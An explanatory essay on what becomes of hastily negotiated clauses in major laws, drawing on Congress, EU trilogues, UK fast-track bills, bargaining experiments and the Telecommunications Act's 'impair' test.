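# What happens to hastily negotiated provisions in major technology laws

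## How a major law is finished and what can become of a clause

Officials and legislators usually spend years on proposals, hearings and rival drafts of a major technology law. Then, with an election, a summit or the end of a session near, they settle some of the most disputed clauses in a few days of bargaining. A late provision is a clause that negotiators first wrote in those last days or weeks, or whose main dispute they settled only then. Some late provisions have kept their exact wording for decades. Regulators, courts or later legislatures have changed others a great deal, and judges have struck a few down.

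What happens to a clause depends largely on who has power over it after negotiations end. The United States and the European Union divide that power differently.

### How Congress finishes a bill

A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical wording before it goes to the president. The early work happens in committees, standing panels of members who specialise in a subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), an overview by Congress's own research staff, the chair of each committee decides which bills get formal attention. The committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and interest groups testify about a proposal's strengths and weaknesses. It then holds a markup, where members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A bill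 can move forward without a hearing, and so can a clause added after the hearing has ended.

The next chance to change the text comes on the floor, where the whole chamber debates the bill. House rules normally require an amendment to stay on the subject of the text it changes, and the majority's leaders usually decide in advance which amendments members may offer. The Senate mostly doesn't require amendments to stay on subject, so it is easier to attach a clause on a new subject there. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, which gives a few undecided senators strong influence over the wording.

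If the two houses pass different versions, they can send amendments back and forth until one side accepts the other's text. Or they can appoint a conference committee, a group of members from both houses that merges the two versions into one. Formally, the committee may settle only the points on which the houses disagree, and may add nothing that appears in neither version (Rybicki, 2021, *Conference Committee and Related Procedures*). If the House votes $10 million for a programme and the Senate $20 million, the agreed figure has to lie between the two.

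In practice the limits are much looser. One house nearly always replaces the other's entire text instead of amending it line by line, which makes it hard to tell where the two versions agree. The conferees may write their own substitute, as long as it stays on the subject. A member who thinks the conferees have gone too far can object on the floor, but the House usually waives such objections beforehand, and 60 senators can vote to waive them in the Senate. Most conference committees hold a single public meeting, sometimes only for opening statements.

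The House is supposed to have the finished text for 72 hours and the Senate for 48, but each can waive its rule, and the House rule lapses in the last six days of a session. Neither house can amend the merged bill, called the conference report. A senator can get a clause struck out if it breaks the rules for these reports, though the altered text must then go back to the House. Otherwise, a member who wants to stop one clause has to vote against the whole bill. This is the main protection for a late provision.

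### American agencies and courts

Many clauses in a large statute tell a federal agency to write the detailed rules after the president signs it. Under the default procedure, set by the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule that binds like a law. The same steps apply when an agency changes or repeals a rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, so a new administration can reopen what the last one decided.

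An agency can sometimes act faster than the courts. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes agency actions that take legal effect immediately, including extensions of compliance deadlines. Even if a judge later finds the process unlawful, the companies have already had the extra time. Congress can overrule an agency by passing an ordinary law, using a fast-track procedure for cancelling rules, or forbidding the agency to spend money on the rule.

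Anyone whom a rule concretely harms can usually challenge it in federal court. The judge will set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its powers under the statute, acted arbitrarily or skipped required steps. Challengers usually have six years to sue. In *Corner Post*, the Supreme Court held that the six years start when the rule injures the challenger, so the limit protects old rules less than it once did (Congressional Research Service, *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, 2025). The company that sued in that case did not exist when the agency finished the rule.

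A second decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, matters more for vague clauses. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this on 28 June 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what the words mean, though they may give weight to the agency's view. If Congress has given the agency a choice, they check only that it stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. If negotiators in a hurry leave a phrase open without saying who is to complete it, a judge now decides what it means. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) suggests that Congress may respond with more specific statutes or more explicit delegations to agencies.

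Compromise is a common reason for vague statutes, along with the wish to cover unforeseen cases and failure to anticipate a problem, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2018 study *Statutory Interpretation*. A court's reading of a vague clause generally stands until Congress amends the law. Congress has overridden the Supreme Court this way fairly often, but *Statutory Interpretation* calls the process lengthy and uncertain. Courts can also strike down a clause that violates the Constitution.

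### How the European Union finishes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally drafts the proposal for an EU law. For a major law, it also publishes an impact assessment, a study of the proposal's likely effects. If the other institutions later add a subject, they may assess the addition but are not required to, so a late insertion can reach the final text without such a study.

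The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states, then have to agree on the same wording. Each first works out its own position. In Parliament, a committee does most of this under a rapporteur, the member in charge of the file. The committee's report becomes the mandate for negotiation unless the full chamber objects. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing by Parliament's research service, reports that members challenged 20 of the 187 such mandates in the 2019–2024 term and overturned none.

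In the Council, national officials examine the proposal first, followed by the member states' ambassadors and then the ministers. The ministers often set out their agreed position in a "general approach", which serves as the Council's mandate.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. The treaties do not mention trilogues, but the decisive bargaining on most contested laws happens there. There were 973 of them in the 2019–2024 term. The negotiators work from a four-column table, with three columns for the institutions' positions and a fourth for compromise wording, which is added as the talks go on. Staff handle much of the technical text between the political meetings. The Commission is supposed to act as an honest broker, though Del Monte cites an expert who thinks it often defends its own draft instead.

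Two time limits put pressure on these talks. Member states chair the Council in six-month turns, and every presidency wants to close certain files before its turn ends, according to the European Parliament's handbook on the procedure (2020). The other limit is Parliament's five-year term.

A trilogue deal is provisional, and the Council of the European Union's *Ordinary legislative procedure* stresses that each institution must still formally approve it. Members of Parliament may table amendments at that point, but few pass, and any that does would reopen the negotiation. In a 2018 judgment, the EU's General Court remarked that legislators mostly adopt trilogue agreements without substantial change. The result is close to the American conference report, which gets a single vote on the whole text. The record of how a clause got into the law is thinner than in the United States, because the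 institutions do not routinely publish the four-column tables during talks, and outsiders still have trouble finding them afterwards.

Between the political deal and the formal vote, lawyer-linguists revise the text so that it reflects the agreement, follows the drafting rules and means the same in every official language. This usually takes eight weeks. Many files were not ready before the June 2024 elections, so Parliament voted on texts that the lawyer-linguists had not finished revising and corrected them afterwards through the corrigendum procedure. The Council of the European Union's *Proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure expected to undergo the Corrigendum Procedure* (2024), the second part of a list from that June, covers 25 files. On 17 September the newly elected Parliament approved twenty corrected texts, including a regulation on the cybersecurity of digital products,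 according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament approves legislative proposals under corrigenda procedure* (2024).

### What an EU law contains, and who works on it afterwards

The binding rules of an EU law are in its articles. The recitals, numbered paragraphs that come before the articles, give the reasons for the law. A recital creates no binding rule, but authorities and courts use it to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to a 2026 amendment of the AI Act, points out. Negotiators who cannot get a sentence into an article can therefore still influence how the law is interpreted by placing it in a recital.

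The articles may also let the Commission adopt delegated acts, which supplement the law or amend its less essential parts and which Parliament or the Council can block. Sometimes the law requires the Commission to adopt one. For example, the 2026 amendment takes certain machinery out of the AI Act's full regime for "high-risk" systems and requires the Commission to write the equivalent duties into the EU's machinery law by delegated act. Those duties should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary.

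Large EU laws seldom apply all at once. The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts were to start applying on four dates between February 2025 and August 2027. Staggered dates give companies time to prepare and legislators time to amend the law before all of it applies. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due on 2 August 2026. The amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, National Law Review reported.

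Disputes over what a provision means usually start in a national court, because national authorities and judges apply most EU law. A judge who is unsure of the meaning can send a question to the Court of Justice of the EU, which is called a preliminary reference. The Court's answer binds courts in every member state, but the national judge decides the case. The judge can also ask the Court whether the provision is valid. Governments and EU institutions can seek its annulment directly within about two months of publication.

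### What can become of a clause

After adoption a clause can meet six fates:

- It stays as written: the clause takes effect on time, and nobody changes its words or their accepted meaning.
- A regulator fills it in: an agency, the Commission or a standards body supplies the detail that the negotiators left out.
- Courts read it in a new way: the words stay the same, but judges give them a wider or narrower meaning than people had expected.
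- The legislature or a regulator postpones it: the duty survives on paper and starts later.
- The legislature narrows or repeals it: an amendment cuts down what the clause covers, or deletes it.
- A court annuls it: the clause conflicts with a constitution or with the EU treaties, and loses its force.

The same clause can go through several of these outcomes in turn. In American cases, a court that sets aside an agency's rule does not annul the statute behind it, so the agency can try again with a new rule.

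### The calendar of four laws

Most of the examples come from two American and two European laws. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 rewrote the rules for telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. It is a financial law, but Congress finished it under the same kind of pressure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data in the EU, and the AI Act regulates artificial intelligence there.

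For the American laws, the date of proposal is the day a member introduced the bill that became law. The Treasury had published its plan for what became Dodd-Frank about six months earlier. The date of adoption is the date of signature for all four. Congress had no fixed deadline for the Telecommunications Act, only an approaching election campaign, but both houses passed the final text on 1 February 1996, one day after the conference committee filed it.

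| Law | Proposal | Final negotiating session | Deadline that pressed on it | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Act | 30 March 1995 | Conference committee; outline deal in December 1995, report filed 31 January 1996 | None fixed; the 1996 election campaign | 8 February 1996 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 2 December 2009 | Conference committee, overnight 24–25 June 2010; reopened on 29 June to change the law's funding | G20 summit in Toronto, 26–27 June 2010 | 21 July 2010 |
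| GDPR | 25 January 2012 | Trilogue of 15 December 2015 | End of 2015, a date set by EU heads of government | 27 April 2016 |
| AI Act | 21 April 2021 | Trilogue of 6–8 December 2023 | End of Spain's Council presidency on 31 December 2023; European elections in June 2024 | 13 June 2024 |

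## What makes a provision hasty

A provision is hasty when it is so new that the people voting on it have had almost no chance to examine it. The date when bargaining ended doesn't show how long anyone had worked on a particular clause. A late provision may settle a question that negotiators have argued about for two years, or someone may have first proposed it that day. A whole law can also be hasty if a legislature drafts and passes it within weeks.

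### Fast laws, late insertions and late settlements

People who call a provision "rushed" may be describing any of three situations.

Sometimes a provision is hasty because the legislature passed the whole law fast. *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), a report by the House of Lords Constitution Committee, examines such laws in the British Parliament. It defines a fast-track bill, following the Clerk of the House of Commons, the lower house's senior official, as one that the government tells Parliament it must pass swiftly and then pushes through by using its control of the timetable. The committee listed more than thirty from the previous twenty years, which David Miers, a law professor, put at under five per cent of all bills. Governments had used the procedure after terrorist attacks, a bank failure and unexpected court rulings, and most often for the Northern Ireland peace process. These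 bills go through the same stages as any other, with shorter gaps between them, so the committee described a spectrum of speed and drew no sharp line.

A late insertion is a late provision on a subject the bill did not already cover. The rest of the bill may have moved at an ordinary pace. One American example is the Durbin Amendment, a limit on debit-card fees that the Senate added to the Dodd-Frank bill during floor debate.

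A late settlement ends a dispute that negotiators have argued over for months. One example is the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

Legislators lack different things in each situation. With a late settlement, the rival positions are on record and the interest groups know the options, but nobody has studied the compromise wording. With a late insertion, there may be no record on the subject. A law passed quickly has a thin record on everything, though it is often short and has the whole chamber's attention for a few days.

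Governments also add older plans to urgent bills. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the committee that the temptation to add something "from the back pocket" to an emergency measure is nearly irresistible. After the Omagh bombing of August 1998, Parliament returned from its recess and passed a terrorism bill in two days. The government used the bill to create an offence it had planned long before, conspiring in the UK to commit crimes abroad. The civil-liberties group Liberty objected to another such addition, the asset-freezing power in the anti-terrorism law of 2001. In 2008 the government used that law to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank.

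### Four tests

The easiest test is to count days. House of Lords guidance, as summarised by the House of Lords Library, recommends gaps between the stages of a long and complex bill that total about six weeks in that house alone. For a single clause, it helps to count both the days since its subject first appeared in any draft and the days since the negotiators fixed the final text. A late settlement has new wording on an old subject, a late insertion adds a new subject and new wording to an old bill, and in a fast law nearly everything is new.

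Another test is whether outsiders could comment on the clause, at a hearing or in a consultation. Speed alone doesn't decide this. In 2008 Parliament took under three weeks to pass a law on anonymous witnesses after a court ruling had put convictions at risk, but the government still consulted the Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the society felt it had influenced the result. The Planning Act of the same year moved much more slowly. A Commons committee held 18 sessions on the bill, but the government introduced a dozen new clauses in the last two. The official record has one paragraph explaining them and no debate afterwards.

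Similarly, an impact assessment that the Commission or a ministry published for the law counts only if it covers the clause as adopted. If negotiators changed the clause afterwards, the assessment describes an earlier version.

The last test, how many people had read the provision before the vote, would be the most informative, but nobody records it. The available substitutes are how long the text was public and how many minutes the chamber spent on it. The Northern Ireland Act 1972 is an extreme case. A court ruled around midday that the army had no legal power to arrest or search people, and by three o'clock the Attorney General was promising legislation that day, while the 30-page judgment was still arriving in instalments by telex. Anthony Bradley, a constitutional lawyer, told the committee that Parliament changed the law before most people could read the ruling.

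### The Data Retention Directive

To help the authorities fight serious crime, the EU's 2006 Data Retention Directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of messages. The Court of Justice declared it invalid on 8 April 2014, and it is now often cited as a rushed law that failed.

According to *Data retention for law enforcement*, a timeline by the European civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, the Commission proposed the Data Retention Directive on 21 September 2005. Parliament's committee adopted its report on 24 November, the Council agreed on its text on 1–2 December, and Parliament voted on 14 December. The vote came 84 days after the proposal, and members had at most 13 days with the Council's text. The GDPR took more than four years.

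However, governments had been discussing the subject well before the directive was drafted. According to the recitals in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), ministers had stressed the value of such records in 2002, and heads of government had asked for rules on storing them in March 2004. By 2005 the Council was working on its own version as a framework decision, a type of law that ministers could then adopt after only consulting Parliament. Parliament had already opposed that plan, according to *EP rejects data retention proposal*, a 2005 report by the digital-rights network EDRi. The directive passed quickly, but it was in part a settlement of this earlier dispute.

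The Data Retention Directive was moderately well consulted on. Before making its proposal, the Commission consulted law enforcement, industry and data-protection experts, and it published an impact assessment of the policy options on the same day as the proposal. The negotiators then changed the storage period. According to the European Parliament's *Electronic communications* (2005), the official summary of the vote, the Commission had proposed one year, and the final text allowed six months to two years. The negotiators also deleted a duty on governments to repay the companies' extra costs. Parliament's lead negotiator, Alexander Alvaro, was so unhappy with the compromise that he withdrew his name from it. The day after the vote, another member, Charlotte Cederschiöld, asked the Commission when it intended to begin and complete the directive's impact assessment, according to EDRi's *European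 parliament adopts data retention directive*.

Some people had certainly read the Council's text. In *The European Parliament and data retention*, an analysis dated 1 December, the law professor Peers (2005) warned that companies would have to store data for up to twice as long as Parliament wanted, and that EU law would leave the authorities' access to the data essentially unregulated.

The European Parliament passed the Data Retention Directive by 378 votes to 197. The Council had threatened to push through its own, much tougher framework decision if members refused the compromise, according to EDRi's *Data Retention Directive adopted by JHA Council* (2006).

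The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union through preliminary references from Ireland and Austria, the Austrian one on behalf of more than 11,000 applicants. The Court declared the directive invalid because it interfered seriously with privacy and data protection without limiting the interference to what was strictly necessary, according to the Court's press release *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014). One reason was that the directive set no objective limit on the authorities' access to the data, which was close to what Peers had warned about. The judges did not object to the speed of the procedure.

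The evidence that a few more months would have saved the directive is weak. The objection was public before the vote, and a majority accepted the text anyway. Careful readers also disagreed about whether the directive was flawed at all. In *Privacy and Law Enforcement in the European Union*, Bignami studied the directive's legislative history in detail and found that the directive protected privacy adequately. In 2025 the Commission was again preparing an impact assessment on data retention, this time constrained by the Court's case law, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (2025).

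### Dangerous dogs and late amendments

Britain's best-known hasty law is the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, which followed a series of attacks on people. It aimed to get rid of pit-bull terriers bred for fighting and required courts to have dogs of that type destroyed. The government scheduled every stage in the House of Commons for a single sitting. The first full debate was to end at 10 p.m., the detailed committee stage at 3 a.m. and the final vote at 4 a.m. Ministers said this was equivalent to two full days.

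But the bill then went through the House of Lords at the normal pace, so a count of days for the whole Act would miss the difference between the two houses. The Home Office had also consulted on the subject a year earlier. The Constitution Committee considered whether the normal timetable in the Lords meant there had never been an emergency, but it pointed to another explanation. The bill arrived in June, too late for both houses to consider it at the normal pace before the long summer recess.

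The witnesses also disagreed about how the Act had failed. Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, a research group on Parliament, said poor drafting had led to a string of court cases that more time could have prevented. Lord Baker, the Home Secretary who introduced the bill, said it had worked until Parliament weakened the destruction rule, after which owners could argue endlessly in court over which dogs were of the pit-bull type. Both accounts may be partly right, because the rule's category was hard to apply and the later change gave owners more reason to dispute it. The Law Society told the committee that rushed legislation is "invariably bad", but when members pressed its representative, he could not name another fast-track law that had proved redundant or unworkable.

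The committee treated late amendments to ordinary bills as a separate problem from emergency legislation, though they can have the same effect. Its most striking example is section 55 of the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002, which allowed the government to refuse support to destitute asylum seekers who had not claimed asylum "as soon as reasonably practicable". The government proposed the clause after the bill had gone through the Commons and the Lords committee stage. Under pressure, it sent parts of the bill back to a Lords committee, which voted to add the clause.

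Parliament's human rights committee had little time to examine the clause, but reported that it could hardly imagine a case in which refusing support would not breach the person's rights. When the bill returned to the Commons, members had less than 15 minutes to debate section 55. Many asylum seekers then went to court, and the Law Lords, then the UK's highest court, eventually held the section unworkable for essentially the reason the committee had given, according to Bradley.

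As with the Data Retention Directive, experts found the weak point before the vote. Because of the hurry, legislators in both cases seem to have lacked time to act on a warning more than a chance to hear one. But critics remember these two because they went badly, so the cases are weak evidence of how often late clauses fail.

Sometimes haste causes confusion rather than a defect in the clause. In 2008 the government added rules against money laundering to a counter-terrorism bill at its last stage in the Lords. The Law Society had to ask the Treasury for an urgent meeting to make sure the rules would not accidentally apply to solicitors.

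### Why deals close at the deadline

People settle late even when there is little to draft, so the hundreds of clauses that negotiators have to draft may not fully explain late provisions. In one sample of civil lawsuits, 70 per cent of the cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) gives these figures as background to its own experiment.

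Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published the classic laboratory evidence for this deadline effect in 1988. In their experiments, pairs of players bargained anonymously by computer over how to divide a set of lottery tickets, and got nothing if they failed to agree before time ran out. Deals clustered in the final seconds. According to Gneezy and colleagues, this clustering is far less sensitive to the details of the bargaining than other parts of the outcome are.

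The 2003 experiment isolates one reason to wait. In each game, a proposer offered a responder a share of 25 tokens worth five cents each. If the responder refused, the proposer had to either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game, which left both with nothing. Each of the 96 participants played 25 games, always in the same role.

If both players care only about money, the proposer will always raise the offer rather than end with nothing, so the responder can refuse until the offer reaches 24 tokens. A deadline reverses this prediction, because the proposer can wait until the last second and make a final offer of one token.

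Real players stayed far from both extremes, but deadlines moved them in the predicted direction. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens without a deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute limit and 10.5 with a one-minute limit. About 13 per cent of games without a time limit ended in no agreement, against 20 per cent with three minutes and 22 per cent with one. A separate experiment, described in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, also produced more failed negotiations under time pressure, but opening offers, concessions and settlements stayed much the same.

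A full chamber voting on a conference report or a trilogue text must in effect accept or reject it, with no time for a counteroffer, which favours whoever controls the final wording. The Council's threat in 2005 put the European Parliament in a similar position.

Theorists have found other reasons to wait. A negotiator in a strong position can show it by holding out. In a model by Chaim Fershtman and Daniel Seidmann, which Gneezy and colleagues mention, someone who rejects an offer can never accept a worse one, and this alone is enough to delay agreement until the deadline. Politicians who have turned down a compromise in public often face the same constraint. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) shows that a bargainer who has lost track of the time may sensibly refuse a final offer. That is less likely to matter in a legislature, where everyone knows the date of the summit.

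The laboratory games mostly concern one sum of money, whereas laws contain many disputes. According to *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (2021), a laboratory study of bargaining over several issues, four decades of research combining bargaining theory and experiments have mostly dealt with single issues. Having several issues gives negotiators another reason to leave clauses open. A party that concedes a point early can't trade it for something later, so each side holds back points it could give up, even on unrelated subjects, until it can trade them in one package.

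The data retention compromise combined several such points. Parliament got crime "prevention" removed from the directive's purposes and won a ban on storing content and independent supervisors for data security. But it had to drop the repayment of companies' costs, which its committee had wanted in full, and accept the longer storage period. None of these points could safely be settled until the others were.

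When an election is near, negotiators also fear that the talks will end with no law. In the United States, every unfinished bill dies when a two-year Congress ends. In Britain, unfinished bills fall when Parliament dissolves for an election, and the parties spend the last days, known as the "wash-up", deciding which ones to save. In 2024, eight bills became law within two sitting days and ten fell, according to *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. One that fell was a tobacco bill with support from several parties, which the next government took up again. The governing party may also drop disputed clauses to get the rest of a bill through, as it did in 2017, when it removed more than half the clauses of a finance bill.

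### The case for deadlines

People who benefit from the existing rules can gain by prolonging the talks. A deadline that everyone takes seriously gives them a reason to settle, and without one there may be no law. Delay can also do damage. In February 2008 Parliament passed a law in three days to nationalise Northern Rock, a failing bank. Ministers feared that a longer debate over its ownership would set off another run.

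A deadline can be necessary and still be too tight. Bradley asked why the Commons had to pass the 24-page Northern Rock bill in seven and a half hours when members could have come back to it the next day. The Law Society's witness thought that nothing in recent years had been too urgent to allow a little more time. *Optimal Deadlines for Agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2010) models the choice of deadline as a trade-off in which delay does harm but can also produce information that leads to a better decision. In a legislature, an extra week is most useful when someone can use it to study the final wording, and much less useful when the parties only repeat their positions.

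Deadlines also put less pressure on negotiators if legislators always hurry to meet the next one. According to Sir Joseph Pilling, a former head of the Northern Ireland Office, Parliament had fast-tracked so many Northern Ireland bills that the parties felt less and less pressure to finish negotiating, because they could see that it would always legislate quickly for them. Chilcot thought it had become too easy for governments to promise during tough talks that they would change the law "by Thursday". Sir Jonathan Phillips, who led the office at the time of the inquiry, thought that each of its urgent bills had been justified, but accepted that using the fast procedure once may lead negotiators to expect it again.

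## Vague words that let both sides agree

When negotiators run out of time, they can choose a word that each side reads in its own way, vote for it together and leave the dispute to a regulator or a court. This is deliberate ambiguity, wording that the parties leave open because they cannot agree on anything more precise.

Delegation and error can look much the same in a law's text. Legislators who delegate openly give the decision to someone they name, usually a regulator. In an error, the drafters meant something definite but wrote something else, such as a reference to the wrong section, or they overlooked a case. The two differ in whether the negotiators knew the words were open and whether they chose who would settle them, but the record rarely shows either. A clause can also combine delegation with deliberate ambiguity, when legislators tell an agency to apply a standard they could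 not agree on.

Many vague words in laws don't come from compromise. A rule against driving at an "unreasonable" speed is vague, but nobody had to make a concession to get it.

### What congressional drafters report

Members of Congress rarely write the text of laws themselves; their staff do. For the largest survey of those staff, *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, the law professors Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 of them over five months in 2011 and 2012. They asked everyone the same 171 questions, in person for about 70 per cent of the interviews and by telephone for the rest. Nearly all the staff were lawyers who either drafted bills for one of 26 committees or worked in the nonpartisan drafting offices of the two houses. Republicans and Democrats were almost equal in number, as were House and Senate staff.

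Respondents gave these reasons for ambiguity in statutes:

| Reason | Share of respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Need for consensus | 99% |
| Complexity of the issue | 93% |
| Lack of time | 92% |
| Wish to leave the decision to an agency | 91% |

These figures don't rank the reasons, because respondents could name all four and most must have done so. The gap between consensus and lack of time is about ten people. The survey shows that nearly every drafter recognises haste as a cause of vague wording, but not how many vague clauses haste produced. A drafter who had seen it happen a few times could give the same answer as one who saw it every month. Haste and compromise probably often work together, since a loose word is the quickest way to get a reluctant member to sign.

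The 137 respondents were volunteers from the roughly 650 committee and drafting-office counsels in Congress at the time. As far as Gluck and Bressman could check, the volunteers were older than their colleagues and came from higher-ranked law schools. The questions concerned drafting in general, so nobody had to explain a particular clause. People may also prefer to remember an oversight as a choice. The researchers did not ask what respondents meant by "ambiguity". They point out that the Supreme Court has heard cases on the meaning of "student", "charge" and "percentile", words that a drafter could hardly have expected to cause trouble.

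Manning (2015), another law professor, found the survey illuminating but thought it did not address the main reason for scepticism about legislative intent. Sceptics argue that several hundred people who vote for a text for different reasons have no single intention for a judge to find. This is a strong objection to relying on staff to learn what Congress "really meant" by a compromise word, but it matters less when asking why the word is there, which staff are well placed to answer.

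Almost all respondents (99 per cent) said drafters want agencies to fill gaps about the details of carrying out a law, but only 28 per cent said the same of major policy questions, and 38 per cent of questions of major economic significance. Several spoke of a duty to settle the big questions in Congress, though some admitted that they leave language open when they can't reach agreement. The clearest sign that drafters want an agency to decide is that the law gives it the power to make rules after public comment, which 88 per cent called always or often relevant.

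Gluck and Bressman concluded that drafters leave statutes ambiguous for reasons other than judicial deference to agencies. In their survey, 82 per cent of respondents knew the *Chevron* doctrine by name and 58 per cent said it played a role in their drafting, as Christopher Walker reported in a review for Jotwell, an online law journal. But it mostly made them think harder about how precise to be. The end of that deference in 2024 has therefore probably changed who resolves the ambiguities more than how many there are. In a second article from the same survey, Bressman and Gluck found that staff saw themselves as writing mainly for agencies and only secondarily for courts, which may help to explain why they tolerate vague wording that would worry a judge.

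### Two open words in the Telecommunications Act

The best-documented American example is the two-part test in section 251(d)(2) of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Until the 1990s, most officials regarded local telephone service as a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. States gave one company in each area an exclusive franchise, and this incumbent owned the wires into people's homes, the switches that directed calls and the trunk lines between them. Congress wanted rivals to enter, but few could afford to duplicate this network.

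The Act therefore gave newcomers three ways to enter the market. They could buy the incumbent's service at a wholesale price and resell it, connect their own network to the incumbent's, or lease separate pieces of the incumbent's network. Lawyers call the third way unbundling, and the pieces "network elements". It was the most valuable of the three because a company that could lease every piece at cost could offer a complete telephone service without laying a wire.

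Section 251(d)(2) was supposed to determine which pieces the incumbents had to lease. It required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to consider "at a minimum" whether access to proprietary elements was "necessary" and whether a lack of access to other elements would "impair" the newcomer's ability to provide the service it wanted to offer. Very little qualifies if these words are read strictly, but nearly everything does if they are read loosely, since almost any missing piece makes a business a little harder to run.

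The House of Representatives' *Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1996), the conference report on the bill, summarises what each house had passed. The Senate bill gave rivals access to the facilities and information "necessary" for carrying calls and for making the two networks work together. The House version required incumbents to offer separate pieces of their networks whenever this was technically feasible. Neither summary contains the impairment test. According to the report, the conferees adopted "a new model for interconnection" that drew on both bills, and added a new definition of "network element". The two-part test therefore took its final form in the conference committee, no later than 31 January 1996, when the committee filed its report.

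The House recessed at 8.40 that evening and met again at 9.13 to receive the text, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on S. 652, Telecommunications Act of 1996*. Both houses voted the next day. The clause settled a known dispute late, since both bills had already dealt with access to the incumbents' networks, but few members can have studied its wording.

The report also explains the agreement at length, going through section 251 almost paragraph by paragraph. On subsection (d), it mentions the FCC's six-month deadline for writing the rules and the protection of state regulations. It doesn't discuss the access test, so readers had only the word "impair" itself from which to work out what the conferees meant.

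The vagueness may have been deliberate. The open test falls between a Senate list of what was necessary and a House duty limited only by technical feasibility, about where one would expect a compromise. But the silence would look the same if the conferees had had no time to think about the word. The clause is also partly a delegation, since it names an agency and gives it power to make rules, which Gluck and Bressman's respondents trusted most as a sign of delegation. Congress clearly meant the FCC to draw up the list but didn't make clear how much the FCC had to leave off it.

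### Four attempts at a list

The FCC needed four attempts to produce rules that the courts would accept. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, recounts the first three in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004).

| FCC rules | When the lack of an element "impaired" a newcomer | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| August 1996 | Its service would get worse or cost more, compared with using other parts of the incumbent's network | Supreme Court set the list aside, January 1999 |
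| 1999 | The lack "materially" reduced its ability to offer the service, allowing for alternatives elsewhere | D.C. Circuit rejected much of it, May 2002 |
| August 2003 | The lack created barriers likely to make entry unprofitable | D.C. Circuit rejected much of it, March 2004 |
| December 2004 | A revised version of the 2003 test, with conclusions drawn from similar markets | D.C. Circuit upheld it, June 2006 |

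The FCC's first list had seven elements, including the wires into homes, switches, trunk lines, and operator and directory services. A newcomer could ask its state regulator for more. The incumbents sued. In 1997 the Eighth Circuit appeals court accepted the FCC's reading of "necessary" and "impair", but the Supreme Court later rejected it.

In *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that the FCC had gone wrong in two ways. It had refused to consider whether a new competitor could make a network element itself or buy it from another supplier, and it had counted any rise in cost, however small, as an impairment. Scalia gave the example of a company whose annual profit falls from 100 per cent of its investment to 99 per cent. The company has perhaps lost some ability to amass earnings, but it can still provide the service. He reasoned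 that if Congress had wanted to open the whole network on such terms, it would have left out section 251(d)(2).

Scalia traced the mistake to a neighbouring clause, which gave rivals access "at any technically feasible point". The FCC had read this as a duty to lease everything that was technically feasible to lease, with "necessary" and "impair" as grounds for an occasional exemption. The Court held that the clause governed only where access should take place. So part of the trouble came from the FCC's reading of that clause, though the two provisions did fit together awkwardly.

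Justice David Souter dissented alone on this point. He wrote that a man who wants to change a light bulb can say he needs a stepladder even if he could stand on a chair, a milk can or eight volumes of Gibbon. He argued that people use "necessary" and "impair" in this weak sense every day, and that the FCC had given a sensible reason for choosing it, since forcing newcomers to duplicate equipment would waste money. Scalia replied that the proper comparison was between a ladder tall enough for the job and one half an inch taller, which nobody would call necessary.

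Souter thought the words were ambiguous enough to allow the FCC's reading, which made this a classic case for deferring to the agency. The majority held that the reading did not fit the ordinary meaning of the words, and that a limit in a statute has to exclude something. It asked for "some limiting standard, rationally related to the goals of the Act", but declined to decide whether this had to be the strict test, borrowed from antitrust law, that the incumbents wanted. Scalia, writing for the majority, ended by complaining that the Act was in many respects "a model of ambiguity or indeed even self-contradiction", and added that Congress knows the agency will resolve the ambiguities Congress chooses to produce.

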